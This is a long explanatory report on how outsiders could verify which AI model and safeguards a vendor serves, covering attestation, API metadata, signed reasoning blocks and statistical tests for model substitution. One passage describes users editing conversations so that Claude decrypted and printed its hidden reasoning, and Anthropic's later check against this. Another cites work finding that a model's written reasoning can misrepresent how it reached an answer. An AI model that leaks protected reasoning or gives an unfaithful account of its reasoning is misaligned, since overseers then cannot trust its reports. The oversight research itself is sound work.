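# Attestation interfaces for frontier AI models: what access, logs and proofs vendors could be required to provide

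## What is an attestation interface?

An attestation interface is a defined way for an outsider, such as a customer, evaluator or regulator, to request a signed statement about an AI model or the evidence behind that statement. The request is usually a call from one program to another. The statement may cover which model is answering, how it was tested or trained, or what it did last month. Vendors, the companies that develop the most capable ("frontier") models and sell access to them, already publish a good deal on these subjects, but outsiders mostly have to take their word for it. How much an interface could reduce that reliance depends on the claim and the kind of evidence the vendor can supply for it.

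A hospital might buy access to a model for summarising patient records because an outside evaluator tested it and reported that it seldom invents a diagnosis and that its filters stop it from disclosing one patient's details to another. The hospital would then want to know whether the model answering its requests is the one the evaluator tested, with the same safeguards switched on.

The hospital reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program sends requests to another and receives replies. The model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into an output. They stay on the vendor's machines or on those of a host, a cloud firm that runs the model but did not develop it. With each request, the model also receives a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions in ordinary language that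 the user may never see. Safeguards are the filters, refusal training and monitors that limit what the model will do.

Most proposals for answering the hospital rely on two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file of any size. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same hash. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check. With both, a vendor can commit to the claim "the file with this hash produced this reply" without handing over the file.

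Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, describe a public model name as a route to a service assembled at the moment of the request from weights, system prompts, a document-retrieval step, misuse classifiers, inference settings, hardware and serving software. Vendors update these parts on their own schedules, often without changing the name. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o conspicuously agreeable, and OpenAI rolled it back within four days. The name stayed the same throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model a few days earlier could not tell whether their findings still held.

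Ristea and Mavroudis formalize the problem. Let *i* be the name and *c* the context of a request (its time, region and account, for example), and write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that the request reaches. The name is stable over a set of contexts *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every *c* in *C*. A claim such as "this model refuses dangerous requests" then asserts both that some configuration passed the test and that requests under the name *i*, anywhere in *C*, reach that configuration. If the name is not stable over *C*, the claim is "unbound": it may be true of some system, but nobody can determine which one. The hospital's *C* ranges from the evaluator's test account, perhaps before the model's release, to the hospital's own account on every day of the contract.

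### Access, logging, attestation, verification

Discussions of outside oversight tend to conflate access, logging, attestation and verification. Access means being able to look, as the evaluator could when it tested the model. Logging means keeping a record. Attestation means making a signed claim, and verification means checking that claim. Any of them can exist without the rest. The evaluator may have had weeks of access and the vendor may log every request, but the hospital still has nothing it can check. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes part of this distinction in its title. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a related distinction for regulators between monitoring, which shows what happened, and verification, which shows that the monitoring report is true.

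Someone also has to act on the result of the check. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes specifications for security chips, points out that a verifier has no effect on security if nobody reads its results. The verifier needs something to grant or withhold, and the hospital has this because it can stop sending records.

Attestations differ in what they establish. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a hardware-assisted regulatory sandbox, divides each attestation into four fields: the values it binds together, the computation that ran, the signed output, and the assertion, which is what a verifier may conclude if the signature is valid. In the hospital's case, the bound values would be hashes of the weights, the system prompt, the filter settings, the request and the reply. The assertion would be that this configuration gave this reply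 to this request. It would not establish whether the summary was medically correct.

Bursell, in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, remarks that people in computing use "attestation" quite loosely, and he reserves it for reports that a chip signs with a key traceable to its manufacturer. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list "attestations about training processes" among the documents a company gives its auditors, alongside organisation charts. Both are attestations in the broad sense of a signed statement that someone else can check or hold the signer to, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

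### The three roles

*RFC 9334*, an architecture for remote attestation by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard terms for the parties. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical specifications, announced it in January 2023 (RFC Editor, *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*). An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to make a decision. In one of the document's examples, which is close to the hospital's position, a healthcare system refuses to send electronic records to any system not known to be in a good state. *RFC 9334* also distinguishes trust, a choice one party makes about another, from trustworthiness, a quality of the other party that may inform that choice.

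In the hospital example, the attester is the machine that runs the model, whether the vendor or a host owns it. The relying party is the hospital. The verifier should be independent of the vendor, such as an audit body or a checking service that the evaluator runs. Somebody also has to supply the reference values, which are the hashes the verifier expects to see. The evaluator is the natural choice, because they can record the hashes on the day of the test. Finally, the chip's manufacturer has to vouch that the key signing the evidence is inside a genuine chip.

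*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out a sequence, for a funding agency that scores applications with a language model, that carries over almost unchanged:

1. The processor measures what it has loaded into a trusted execution environment (a part of the chip that isolates a running program from the machine's owner). The measurement is a chain of hashes over the software, the weights, the prompt template and the security settings.
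2. The processor signs the measurement together with a timestamp and a nonce, a random number used once so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. A verifier that the agency does not run compares the result with a manifest of approved hashes.
4. The agency has already signed that manifest and placed it in a public log, so it cannot quietly redefine "approved" afterwards.

For the hospital, the evaluator rather than the vendor would do best to sign the manifest.

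RFC 9334 lets one body hold several roles, so a buyer needs to check who holds each one. If the vendor runs the verifier and also supplies the reference values, a passing result shows only that the system passed the vendor's own check against the vendor's own values. Bursell makes a similar point about hosts: a customer who wants a protected environment because they distrust the host has little reason to accept the host's word that it has provided one.

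The evidence can also reach the verifier by two routes. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the vendor's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, gets back a result, and shows that result to each customer. In their background-check model, the customer receives the evidence and forwards it, unread, to a verifier of its choice. Only the passport model needs a result format that every customer can read, but the background-check model may reveal the evidence to customers. A vendor with thousands of customers and a lot of confidential information would probably prefer the passport model.

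### What an outsider may want checked

The hospital's question is only about the model and its safeguards. Other outsiders will have more questions, and so will the hospital when something goes wrong. The claims fall into five groups.

- Model identity, meaning which weights produced the reply. Since the weights are a file, a hash can pin them down exactly.
- Configuration and safeguards: the system prompt, filters, tools and settings around the weights. The tested weights with the filters off are, for the hospital's purposes, a different product.
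- Test results. Here the claim is that a particular test ran on a particular model and gave a particular score. *Attestable Audits* (2025), a design for running benchmarks in trusted execution environments, binds each result to hashes of the weights and code and to an approved version of the test. It also keeps the test data confidential, so that vendors cannot prepare for it.
- Use and incidents, such as who used the model, what it did, and what went wrong.
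- Facts about training, for instance whether patient records went into it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes re-running parts of a training run and comparing the resulting hash with that of the model in service.

Cryptography is more useful for some groups than for others. A hash can be used to check that two files are the same, but not that a vendor has reported every incident, because a hash cannot reveal an incident that was left out.

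### Ranking the evidence

The table sorts evidence for any of these claims by how much trust in the vendor it still requires, from most to least.

| Evidence | In the hospital's case | What the hospital must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned statement | A web page naming the model and its test scores | The vendor, for everything |
| Signed statement | A signed declaration that the tested model is in service | The vendor's honesty and competence |
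| Log | A dated record of the versions in service, built so that later edits show | The vendor, to have entered everything truthfully at the time |
| Hardware evidence | A chip-signed report with hashes of weights and software | The chip maker, whoever set up and guards the machine, and the source of the reference values |
| Mathematical proof | A proof that weights with a given hash produced the reply | The mathematics, the proof software, and the record linking that hash to the tested model |

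*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates self-reported evaluations as giving "very little confidence" on their own. A signature establishes who made a statement, which matters if the statement turns out to be false and the hospital takes legal action, but it does not make the statement more likely to be true. With a log, a vendor that has committed to a record also cannot rewrite it later without leaving traces. Trusted Computing Group notes that a public log of software versions does not mean that anyone inspected them, though it does prevent an operator from deploying a malicious version and then hiding it.

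Hardware evidence is the first kind on the list that does not rely on the vendor's own account. If the vendor changes anything in the measured configuration, the report changes too. Even so, Ristea and Mavroudis assume a vendor that sets up the environment correctly and runs it honestly, and they say the method fails against one that controls the attestation machinery from end to end. Mathematical proofs would remove most of that assumption, but the kinds of evidence that require the least trust in the vendor are also the hardest for the hospital to get. Ansari puts hardware attestation of model replies roughly two to three years from deployment and zero-knowledge proofs (which establish that a computation ran as stated without revealing the model) five to ten. In his reading of vendor documentation dated 22 May 2026, none of the model APIs from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Vertex AI or AWS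 Bedrock offered hardware attestation.

Brundage and colleagues sort whole audits into four "AI Assurance Levels" on a similar principle. At the lowest level, auditors work for a few weeks, mostly through an API, and largely trust what the company tells them. At the next, they spend months, rely mainly on direct evidence, and confirm that the model they examined is the one in service, which is the hospital's question. Only the highest level includes hardware attestation. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible, either technically or organisationally.

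The ranking measures only trust in the vendor. A flawless proof that a certain file produced a reply is of little use if nobody competent ever tested the file. Trusted Computing Group says a hash becomes meaningful only once it is tied to something like an audit. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. A hospital with perfect hardware evidence would still rely on the evaluator's findings and be exposed to anything the evaluator missed.

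### No agreed "attestation API"

The term "attestation API" can refer to different services. Intel has published API documentation for an attestation service that covers SGX, its own trusted execution environment, and is not specific to language models. Some smaller hosts offer attestation endpoints for AI workloads. As of October 2026, Phala's *Attestation Report* documents a call that takes a fresh nonce and returns a report on the software serving the API, while Prem's *Attestation* describes CPU and GPU attestation for that company's service. The meaning can also change within one company. According to Phala's *Attestation report*, a companion page, an older address that once returned the attestation of the model behind the gateway (the server that receives requests) now returns the gateway's own. A customer who expects the model's attestation from that address could therefore receive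 a valid report about the wrong machine.

The IETF's vocabulary does not fill the gap. RFC 9334 is an informational document, not on the track to becoming an internet standard, and it leaves data formats to be defined elsewhere. *AIR v1* (2026), an Internet-Draft from July, proposes a signed receipt for individual model replies on the ground that no standard, portable one exists. That is still true for now, since an Internet-Draft is only a working proposal.

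One format would not serve everybody. The hospital needs a quick, automatic answer when it sends a record, and it can get one without seeing the vendor's secrets. Evaluators are looking for what the vendor missed or left out, so an interface that covers only the questions the vendor foresaw is of little use to them. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September with more than 100 signatories, asks for evaluation of significant incidents and of training, deployment and oversight practices, as well as of the systems themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. Part of that work is reading documents and questioning staff, which API calls cannot replace.

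Regulators, by contrast, need historical records that cover every customer. In late December 2025, reports emerged that xAI's Grok could generate sexualised images of minors. The European Commission opened proceedings, and a coalition of US state attorneys general demanded corrective action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI later deployed to fix the problem. A check like the hospital's would not have helped regulators find out, because it is made at the time of a request and then discarded.

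## What do today's model APIs let a customer check?

The large vendors return data with each reply, such as the model's name, how much text it processed, and sometimes a summary of its reasoning or a list of sources. Almost all of this data is unsigned, so it is the weakest kind of evidence in the table above. The hospital can use it to find faults in its own software or question a bill, but not to establish which weights produced a patient summary.

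Anthropic and Google also attach cryptographic signatures to their models' reasoning. Only the vendor can check these signatures, so although they resemble an early form of attestation, they protect the vendor from its customers.

### What comes back with a reply

The most detailed figures are for billing. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and vendors charge by the token. Ansari reviewed documentation saved on 22 May 2026 and found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report token counts for each request, and that AWS Bedrock, Amazon's hosting service, passes on the counts for the models it hosts. Anthropic and OpenAI also separately report reasoning tokens, which a model uses to work through a problem before it answers.

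The hospital can recount the tokens in the text it sent and received, but it cannot check the number billed for reasoning, because the vendor withholds most of that text. Anthropic's documentation page *Thinking*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, states that the company charges for the full reasoning even when it returns only a summary or nothing, and that the billed count will not match the visible text.

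Model names are a little more informative. OpenAI gives many versions a dated name, including two from August and November 2024 that share the public name GPT-4o. A customer who requests a dated name avoids being moved to a newer version when the vendor switches the general name to one. OpenAI also promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, barring safety or compliance concerns, but as little as two weeks for a preview model. Software can read the retirement date from an optional field in OpenAI's list of models, which helps the hospital plan its next evaluation. But the vendor assigns the dated name and gives customers no hash to check it against, and the name does not cover the filters and serving software around the weights.

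Customers with a legal duty to keep records in one country will care about the processing region. In Ansari's May snapshots, Anthropic accepted a region setting of "us" or "global" with a request, Google tied the region to the address the customer called, and AWS offered profiles that route requests across several regions. OpenAI let eligible accounts set a region for new projects. Ansari points out that these options all concern where a service admits and routes a request, and that none of them measures where the chip that did the work is located.

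AWS, Google and OpenAI provide account audit logs, which record activity on the customer's side. Google customers have to switch on the log of data access separately from the log of administrative changes. After an incident, the hospital could use such a log to find out which of its staff or programs had access. The log probably would not show a change the vendor made to a misuse filter.

Citations are the one item a customer can check with little trust in the vendor, since a doctor can open the cited document and see whether it supports the sentence. This checks the answer but not the system that produced it. According to Ansari, the model itself generates the citations, and none of the four companies offers a tamper-evident link between an answer and the documents the system retrieved.

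### How much of the reasoning a customer sees

A model's reasoning might show a customer how it reached an answer and whether it ignored an instruction. None of the three vendors now documents a way to get the raw reasoning text through its API. Their reasons involve misuse and competitors copying their models.

Anthropic returns either a summary of the reasoning or an empty field, and on its newer models the field is empty unless the customer asks for the summary. A second, unnamed model writes the summary, so the hospital reads that model's account of the reasoning rather than its own model's words. On several of the newest models, asking for the reasoning in the answer itself may result in a refusal. OpenAI also returned only summaries in the May snapshots.

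Ansari's account of the other two vendors does not match their current documentation. He reports that Anthropic returns the raw reasoning to callers who choose a display mode called "enabled". In Anthropic's documentation, "enabled" is a value of a different setting, which turns reasoning on, and no display setting returns the raw text. He also reports that Google's API returns only an encrypted signature, but Google's documentation of 1 December 2026 describes a readable summary that customers can switch on or off. The products may have changed since May, or he may have misunderstood them, so anybody drafting a requirement from his survey should check the vendors' documentation first.

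It can be hard to tell even whether the model reasoned at all. If a customer's software changes the reasoning setting partway through a task, Anthropic's API turns reasoning off for that request without reporting an error. Anthropic advises customers to check the reply for a block of reasoning. But on the adaptive setting, the model may also skip reasoning when a request is simple, so a customer who finds no block can't tell whether the API turned reasoning off or the model skipped it.

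Even if customers could see the raw text of a model's reasoning, it might mislead them. Ansari cites work by Turpin and colleagues showing that a model's written reasoning sometimes misrepresents how it arrived at its answer. He therefore rates displayed reasoning, which vendors can already supply, as a poor defence against anyone of more than medium capability.

### Signatures on reasoning blocks

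The full reasoning does leave Anthropic's servers, but as an encrypted copy in a field named "signature" in each block of reasoning. The copy is included because a model often has to stop partway through a task and wait for a tool, which is software it can call, and the customer then sends the conversation back so that the model can continue. For example, the hospital's model might need a laboratory result before it can finish a summary.

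1. The model reasons about the record and asks for the result. Anthropic's server encrypts the reasoning and returns it in the signature field, together with the request for the tool.
2. The hospital's software fetches the result and sends it to Anthropic with the earlier conversation, including the block of reasoning exactly as it arrived.
3. Anthropic's server decrypts the field, confirms that a Claude model generated the block, and puts the original reasoning back in front of the model. If the hospital has typed its own text into a block that came back empty, the server ignores it.
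4. On newer models the server also checks that the system prompt, the tool definitions and the earlier messages are the ones that produced the block. If they are not, it returns an error, unless the customer has opted to have the block removed instead.

The last check is recent. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users had found they could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block. They could then use that reasoning to train another model. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on four other models it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

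Google's design is similar. Its *Thought signatures* page compares a signature to a "save state" from which the model resumes once it has the tool's result. Gemini 3 models reject a request that leaves out a required signature on a tool call. The Korean edition of the page, *사고 서명* (as of 1 December 2026), limits the use of a signature to the same conversation, a compatible model and the same customer project. Signatures do not expire, but if any of these conditions is not met, the service continues without the old reasoning.

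Google also documents an exception for tool calls that its API didn't generate, such as those in a conversation brought over from another model. Customers can enter a fixed value in place of the signature, and the service skips the check. A tool call in a saved Gemini conversation is therefore not evidence on its own that Gemini generated it.

In RFC 9334's terms, the vendor is attester, verifier and relying party at once, while the customer only carries the block back and forth. The vendor learns that the customer has not forged or altered the model's reasoning, but the customer learns nothing about the vendor.

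Suppose a summary turns out to be wrong, and the hospital gives the block to an auditor as proof of which model wrote it. The auditor cannot check it alone, because neither company documents a public key for these fields, and Anthropic tells customers not to interpret them. The auditor would have to send the block to Anthropic's API. If the block came from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the auditor's account had no link to the hospital's, the API would drop the block and still answer the request, without returning an error.

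The API's acceptance of a block does not identify which model version produced it, because Claude Opus 5.5 accepts blocks from Opus 5 and from earlier Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. Acceptance also would not expose a vendor that had quietly served a cheaper model, since the vendor's server could sign that model's reasoning too. The two companies' documented checks cover the reasoning and the conversation around it, and none involves a hash of the weights or the state of the filters. At Anthropic, the answer that the doctor reads has no signature field of its own.

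Using Claude through a cloud host does not give the customer an independent check on Anthropic. AWS's *Thinking encryption* documents the same field for Claude models on Bedrock, and Anthropic says that a value generated on one platform generally works on another.

Vendors could partly answer the hospital's question with techniques they already use. Anthropic, for example, could sign each answer together with the model's exact version and publish the public key. The auditor could then confirm that Anthropic had made the statement, but the signature wouldn't prove that the stated version produced the answer.

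### Ansari's survey of what is ready

Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a preprint dated 10 September 2026, is an attempt to rate this whole field. It covers twenty mechanisms for governing models in use: six that monitor, seven that verify and seven that enforce. Ansari read three of the four companies' May documentation closely and surveyed that of AWS Bedrock more lightly. He rates each mechanism on a four-point scale:

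- Currently deployable: a major provider has the commercial basis for it in production.
- Near-term: the technology exists but needs integration or scaling up, which would take roughly two to three years.
- Requires R&D: key components are missing, and the wait is roughly five to ten years.
- Speculative: the idea exists only as an academic concept.

Fifteen of the twenty are in the first group. Two are near-term and two require R&D. The last, measuring the energy used by each request, is speculative. The ratings that matter most for attestation are less encouraging than the total:

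| Mechanism | Rating | Products in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation of a model's replies | Near-term | Google, AWS and Nvidia offer the components, but none of the four model APIs exposes them |
| A certificate for each output, binding it to the input, weights and environment | Requires R&D | None; signatures on reasoning are the closest |
| Signing of tool calls and reasoning | Currently deployable | Anthropic and Google |
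| Evaluation reporting, as a plain description of results | Currently deployable | Services from OpenAI, Google and AWS, all unsigned |
| Evaluation results with cryptographic proof | Requires R&D | None |

Ansari counts the last two rows as one mechanism with a split rating and includes it among the fifteen. He attributes the delay in hardware attestation to vendors' product decisions, not to missing technology.

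The top rating given to these fifteen mechanisms means that some commercial basis exists for each, not that a regulator could rely on it against a dishonest party. Ansari assesses that separately by testing each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, with three levels of capability in each of four roles: developer, deployer, user and fine-tuner (someone who retrains a model to change its behaviour). Citation logging is among the fifteen, but he does not rate it adequate against any of the twelve.

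The mechanisms work best against ordinary users and worst against state-level deployers, meaning governments or similar actors that run the model themselves. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a low-capability user, six against a medium-capability user and three against a state-level user. None is adequate against a state-level deployer, though hardware attestation, signing and rate limits are rated partial. Most of the mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever operates the platform, and a state can run a model on its own machines, where a vendor's filters, logs and off-switches don't apply.

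A hospital has more reason to worry about a commercial deployer that wants to cut costs, which is closer to Ansari's medium level. Only hardware attestation and signing remain adequate at that level, and he rates hardware attestation as if vendors had already built it into their APIs. His rating for signing looks too generous for the hospital's case. He reasons that a deployer cannot forge the signature, which is true of a firm that serves someone else's model, but a vendor that serves its own model holds the signing key. His matrix includes the developer as an adversary, but he marks signing "not applicable" there because he assumes the developer acts before the model is in use.

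The ratings are mostly Ansari's own judgment. A second rater scored seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with him on five. On the other two, signing and the display of reasoning, the second rater was one step more cautious. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance on which 1 is perfect, is 0.74 if small disagreements count for less than large ones and 0.53 if they all count the same. Neither figure is very stable with only seven items, and Ansari warns against relying on kappa here. He is also inconsistent about evaluation reporting, which he credits to three companies in one place and all four in another.

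The sample leaves out smaller hosts such as Phala and Prem, which already offer hardware attestation. The near-term rating therefore describes when the four large companies might offer such a check, so a customer willing to use an open model on a smaller host may not have to wait.

### The end of OpenAI's Evals

OpenAI is shutting down Evals, one of the products behind the rating for evaluation reporting. Evals let customers test a model's outputs against their own criteria on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI (2026) announced the shutdown on 3 June 2026, and Evals was due to become read-only on 31 October. As of 18 November, OpenAI's page on retired products listed Evals as read-only, with the shutdown still set for 30 November.

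OpenAI recommends that customers move to Promptfoo, an open-source tool they can run on their own machines. They lose little for verification, because according to Ansari, OpenAI never signed the results of Evals, so a customer could not have used them to prove anything to a third party. With Promptfoo, the hospital can keep the test questions, scoring rules and results itself, and repeat the test whenever it likes. But the tool still reaches the model through the vendor's API, under the vendor's name for it, so if the scores change from one month to the next, the hospital will have to work out whether the model has changed.

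## Can an outsider tell which model is answering?

An outsider can usually tell which model is answering if they can also question a copy they know to be genuine. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) distinguished 16 current models from one another with 250 short questions per test. For the four models they priced, a test cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents. They designed the test for customers of relays, which are firms that resell access to other companies' models. In most cases, the official API served as the genuine copy.

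The hospital buys directly from the vendor, so it has no second copy of the model to compare with. If the evaluator kept a sample of the model's answers from its test, the hospital could still learn whether the model has changed since then.

### How a name comes to cover a different model

Model substitution means serving a different, altered or cheaper model than the one named. Much of it has ordinary causes. Hosts often store each weight with fewer digits ("quantization"), which saves memory and slightly changes the answers. They also update their serving software, move to other chips, or send some requests to a smaller model at busy hours. Vendors retrain a model after someone finds a way past its safeguards, and they edit its system prompt. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, count three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's Grok ran on the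 platform X with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

Companies rarely tell customers about optimizations that alter a model's output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined nine companies that served Meta's open Llama models and found that only two disclosed such optimizations.

Some substitution looks like fraud. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", services that sell access to closed models in regions the vendors don't serve, without documenting where they send the requests. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. They then requested eight models from each of three services and tested each one with a fingerprinting tool, which sends crafted questions and matches the answers to a database of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the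 closest match was not the model requested. Two services sold a "GPT-5" whose answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

In four of the eleven, the match was a larger or newer model from the same family, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. That doesn't suggest that the reseller cheated; the tool may have erred or the service may have been careless. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At those rates, most of the eleven are probably real substitutions, although the test covered only three honest endpoints.

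The medical results matter more to a hospital. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's API and about 37% through each of the three services. Yet the fingerprint had matched the right model at all three, so a match by this method did not guarantee that customers got the service they had paid for.

### Why the same question gets different answers

Two endpoints often give different replies to the same question even when they run the same model, so an outsider who compares one reply from each can't conclude from a mismatch that the models differ.

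Part of the variation is deliberate. For every possible next token the model computes a score *z*, and the server then draws a token at random with probability

P(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ*ⱼ* exp(*zⱼ*/*T*)

where *T* is a setting called temperature. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at *T* = 1 and 88% of the time at *T* = 0.5. As *T* approaches zero it picks that token every time.

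The rest comes from how servers work. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the mix affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and so how it rounds them. Consecutive requests may also go to different chips. In August 2025 Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, and the log-probabilities it returned for the same next token fluctuated around an average. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in rounding can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply may then differ.

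Setting the temperature to zero therefore removes only the deliberate part of the randomness. It also discards information because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the tester then compares only the most likely tokens and ignores how the model spreads its probability over the others. Most testers instead accept the randomness and compare many answers.

### Comparing two sets of answers

In a two-sample test, the tester collects one set of answers from a trusted reference and another from the API, then checks whether both could come from the same distribution. The test produces a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two sources were the same. The tester fixes a threshold beforehand, often 5%, and rejects the hypothesis that the sources are the same if the p-value is below it. The test's power is the probability that it detects a real difference.

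Suppose the genuine model answers "yes" to some question 60% of the time and the substitute 50% of the time. For a 5% threshold and 80% power, the number of queries needed from each is roughly

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where *p* and *q* are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the threshold and 0.84 from the power. This gives 384, and a slightly more exact version gives 388, so a tester should plan on about 390 queries to each. The gap between the rates matters most because the formula squares it. If the substitute says "yes" 55% of the time, the tester needs about 1,530 queries to each, but at 30% about 40 are enough. A large stored reference also helps. With 1,000 genuine answers on file, the 60-to-50 case takes only about 240 new queries.

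Miao and colleagues use both effects. Their prompts ask the model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, and models have strong and differing preferences among the options. For each of five prompts, they store 1,000 answers from the reference and collect 50 from the suspect. A chi-squared test compares how often each option came up and gives one p-value per prompt. They combine the five p-values by averaging tan[π(½ − *p*)]. This grows very large as *p* approaches zero, so one prompt with a very small p-value can be enough to distinguish the models even if the other four show no difference.

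They tested all 240 ways of substituting one of the 16 models for another. The average p-value was between 0.001 and 0.0001 for most pairs, compared with 0.5 or more when the model was genuine. The hardest substitution to detect was Tencent's Hy3 for GLM-5.3, at about 0.005. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. That figure is less reassuring about false alarms, because only one in sixteen of the comparisons behind it involved a genuine model, so a test that wrongly flagged genuine models 8% of the time could still have scored 99.5%.

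*KBF* (2026) uses questions that the genuine model answers consistently and, where useful, that a cheaper model answers differently. The method caught all 155 substitutions that would have saved a seller money and flagged none of the 16 genuine endpoints. With so few genuine endpoints, the result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

A rejection shows that something differs, but the weights may be the same. Miao and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed its settings in 26 ways, from a neutral system prompt to a long block of irrelevant text. The test still accepted Claude Sonnet 5.5 at least 69% of the time under each of the small changes. For DeepSeek Flash, an instruction to answer in lower case or in a particular format was enough to cause a rejection almost every time. The test rejected GPT-6 Sol every time under all the large changes they tried on it.

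This is partly useful to the hospital, which also wants to know if the system prompt has changed. But it makes a failed test weak evidence of fraud, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor what had changed.

### Longer texts

Multiple-choice prompts are cheap, but they are far from the work the hospital is paying for. Two summaries of the same patient record will almost never be word-for-word identical, so counting how often each answer occurs is useless. Gao and colleagues instead measure how similar the answers are, with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It takes the average similarity between two answers from the reference, adds the average similarity between two answers from the API, and subtracts twice the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other:

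MMD(*P*, *Q*) = E[*k*(*x*, *x*′)] + E[*k*(*y*, *y*′)] − 2E[*k*(*x*, *y*)]

Here *x* and *x*′ are answers from the reference *P*, and *y* and *y*′ are answers from the API *Q*, all to the same prompt. E means the average, and *k* is any suitable measure of similarity. If *P* and *Q* are the same, the terms cancel and the result is zero.

In the yes-or-no example, let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Two reference answers match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, two substitute answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches a substitute answer with probability 0.50. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02.

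For real text, Gao and colleagues let *k* count the positions at which two answers have the same token. To see how large an MMD chance would produce, they shuffle the two sets together many times or draw fresh pairs of samples from the reference. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (altered to put a hidden statistical mark in their text). It detected almost every swap of one model for another, but it detected some swaps within the Llama family only about three-quarters of the time.

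In summer 2024 they applied it to 31 commercial Llama endpoints, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One of Perplexity's endpoints differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts that passed every test. The results for those hosts are now out of date, but the method is still in use. Zhang and colleagues ran it alongside their fingerprints and found that it missed about 19% of substitutions in their controlled trial. It did little better when GLM-4-9B replaced GPT-5 (18% missed) than when one version of Gemini Flash replaced another (21%).

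A quantized copy of a model is harder to detect than a different model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites a 2025 audit by Cai and colleagues in which fingerprinting methods failed to detect quantized substitutes. The paper's own test compares the API with an authentic copy of the model that the tester runs locally. The hospital could use this test for Llama but not for a closed model, which it cannot download.

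### Watching for changes with log-probabilities

Log-probabilities make small changes to a model much easier to detect. They show how likely several possible tokens were, while a sampled token shows only which one the model produced.

Chauvin and colleagues send the letter "x", request one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. They do this about ten times in each of two periods, average each token's log-probability within each period, and take the mean absolute difference between the periods. They then compute a p-value by shuffling, as in the test by Gao and colleagues. The method compares an API with its own past, so it needs no outside reference.

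In tests on 290 altered versions of five small open models, the method scored the altered model above an unaltered one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the MMD test. A set of 100 algebra questions reached 87.8%, and the gap between that and 91.5% may be due to chance. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents with the log-probability method, $146 with the MMD test and $332 with the algebra questions.

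At such prices they could check 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year at one host, Fireworks, and 0.8 at another, Chutes. These are changes in output, which a move to new chips could cause as easily as a new model could.

Few APIs return the log-probabilities this kind of check requires. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, returned them, including endpoints for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series. Vendors have a reason to withhold log-probabilities, which can reveal details of a model's internal design.

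### Recomputing the answer

Someone who holds the weights can run a stronger test than comparing samples: they can run the same prompt through their own copy and check whether it would have produced that reply. If the server reveals its sampling seed, the number that determines the random draws, the checker can reproduce those draws. Rounding may still differ between the two runs, so the checker has to allow a tolerance.

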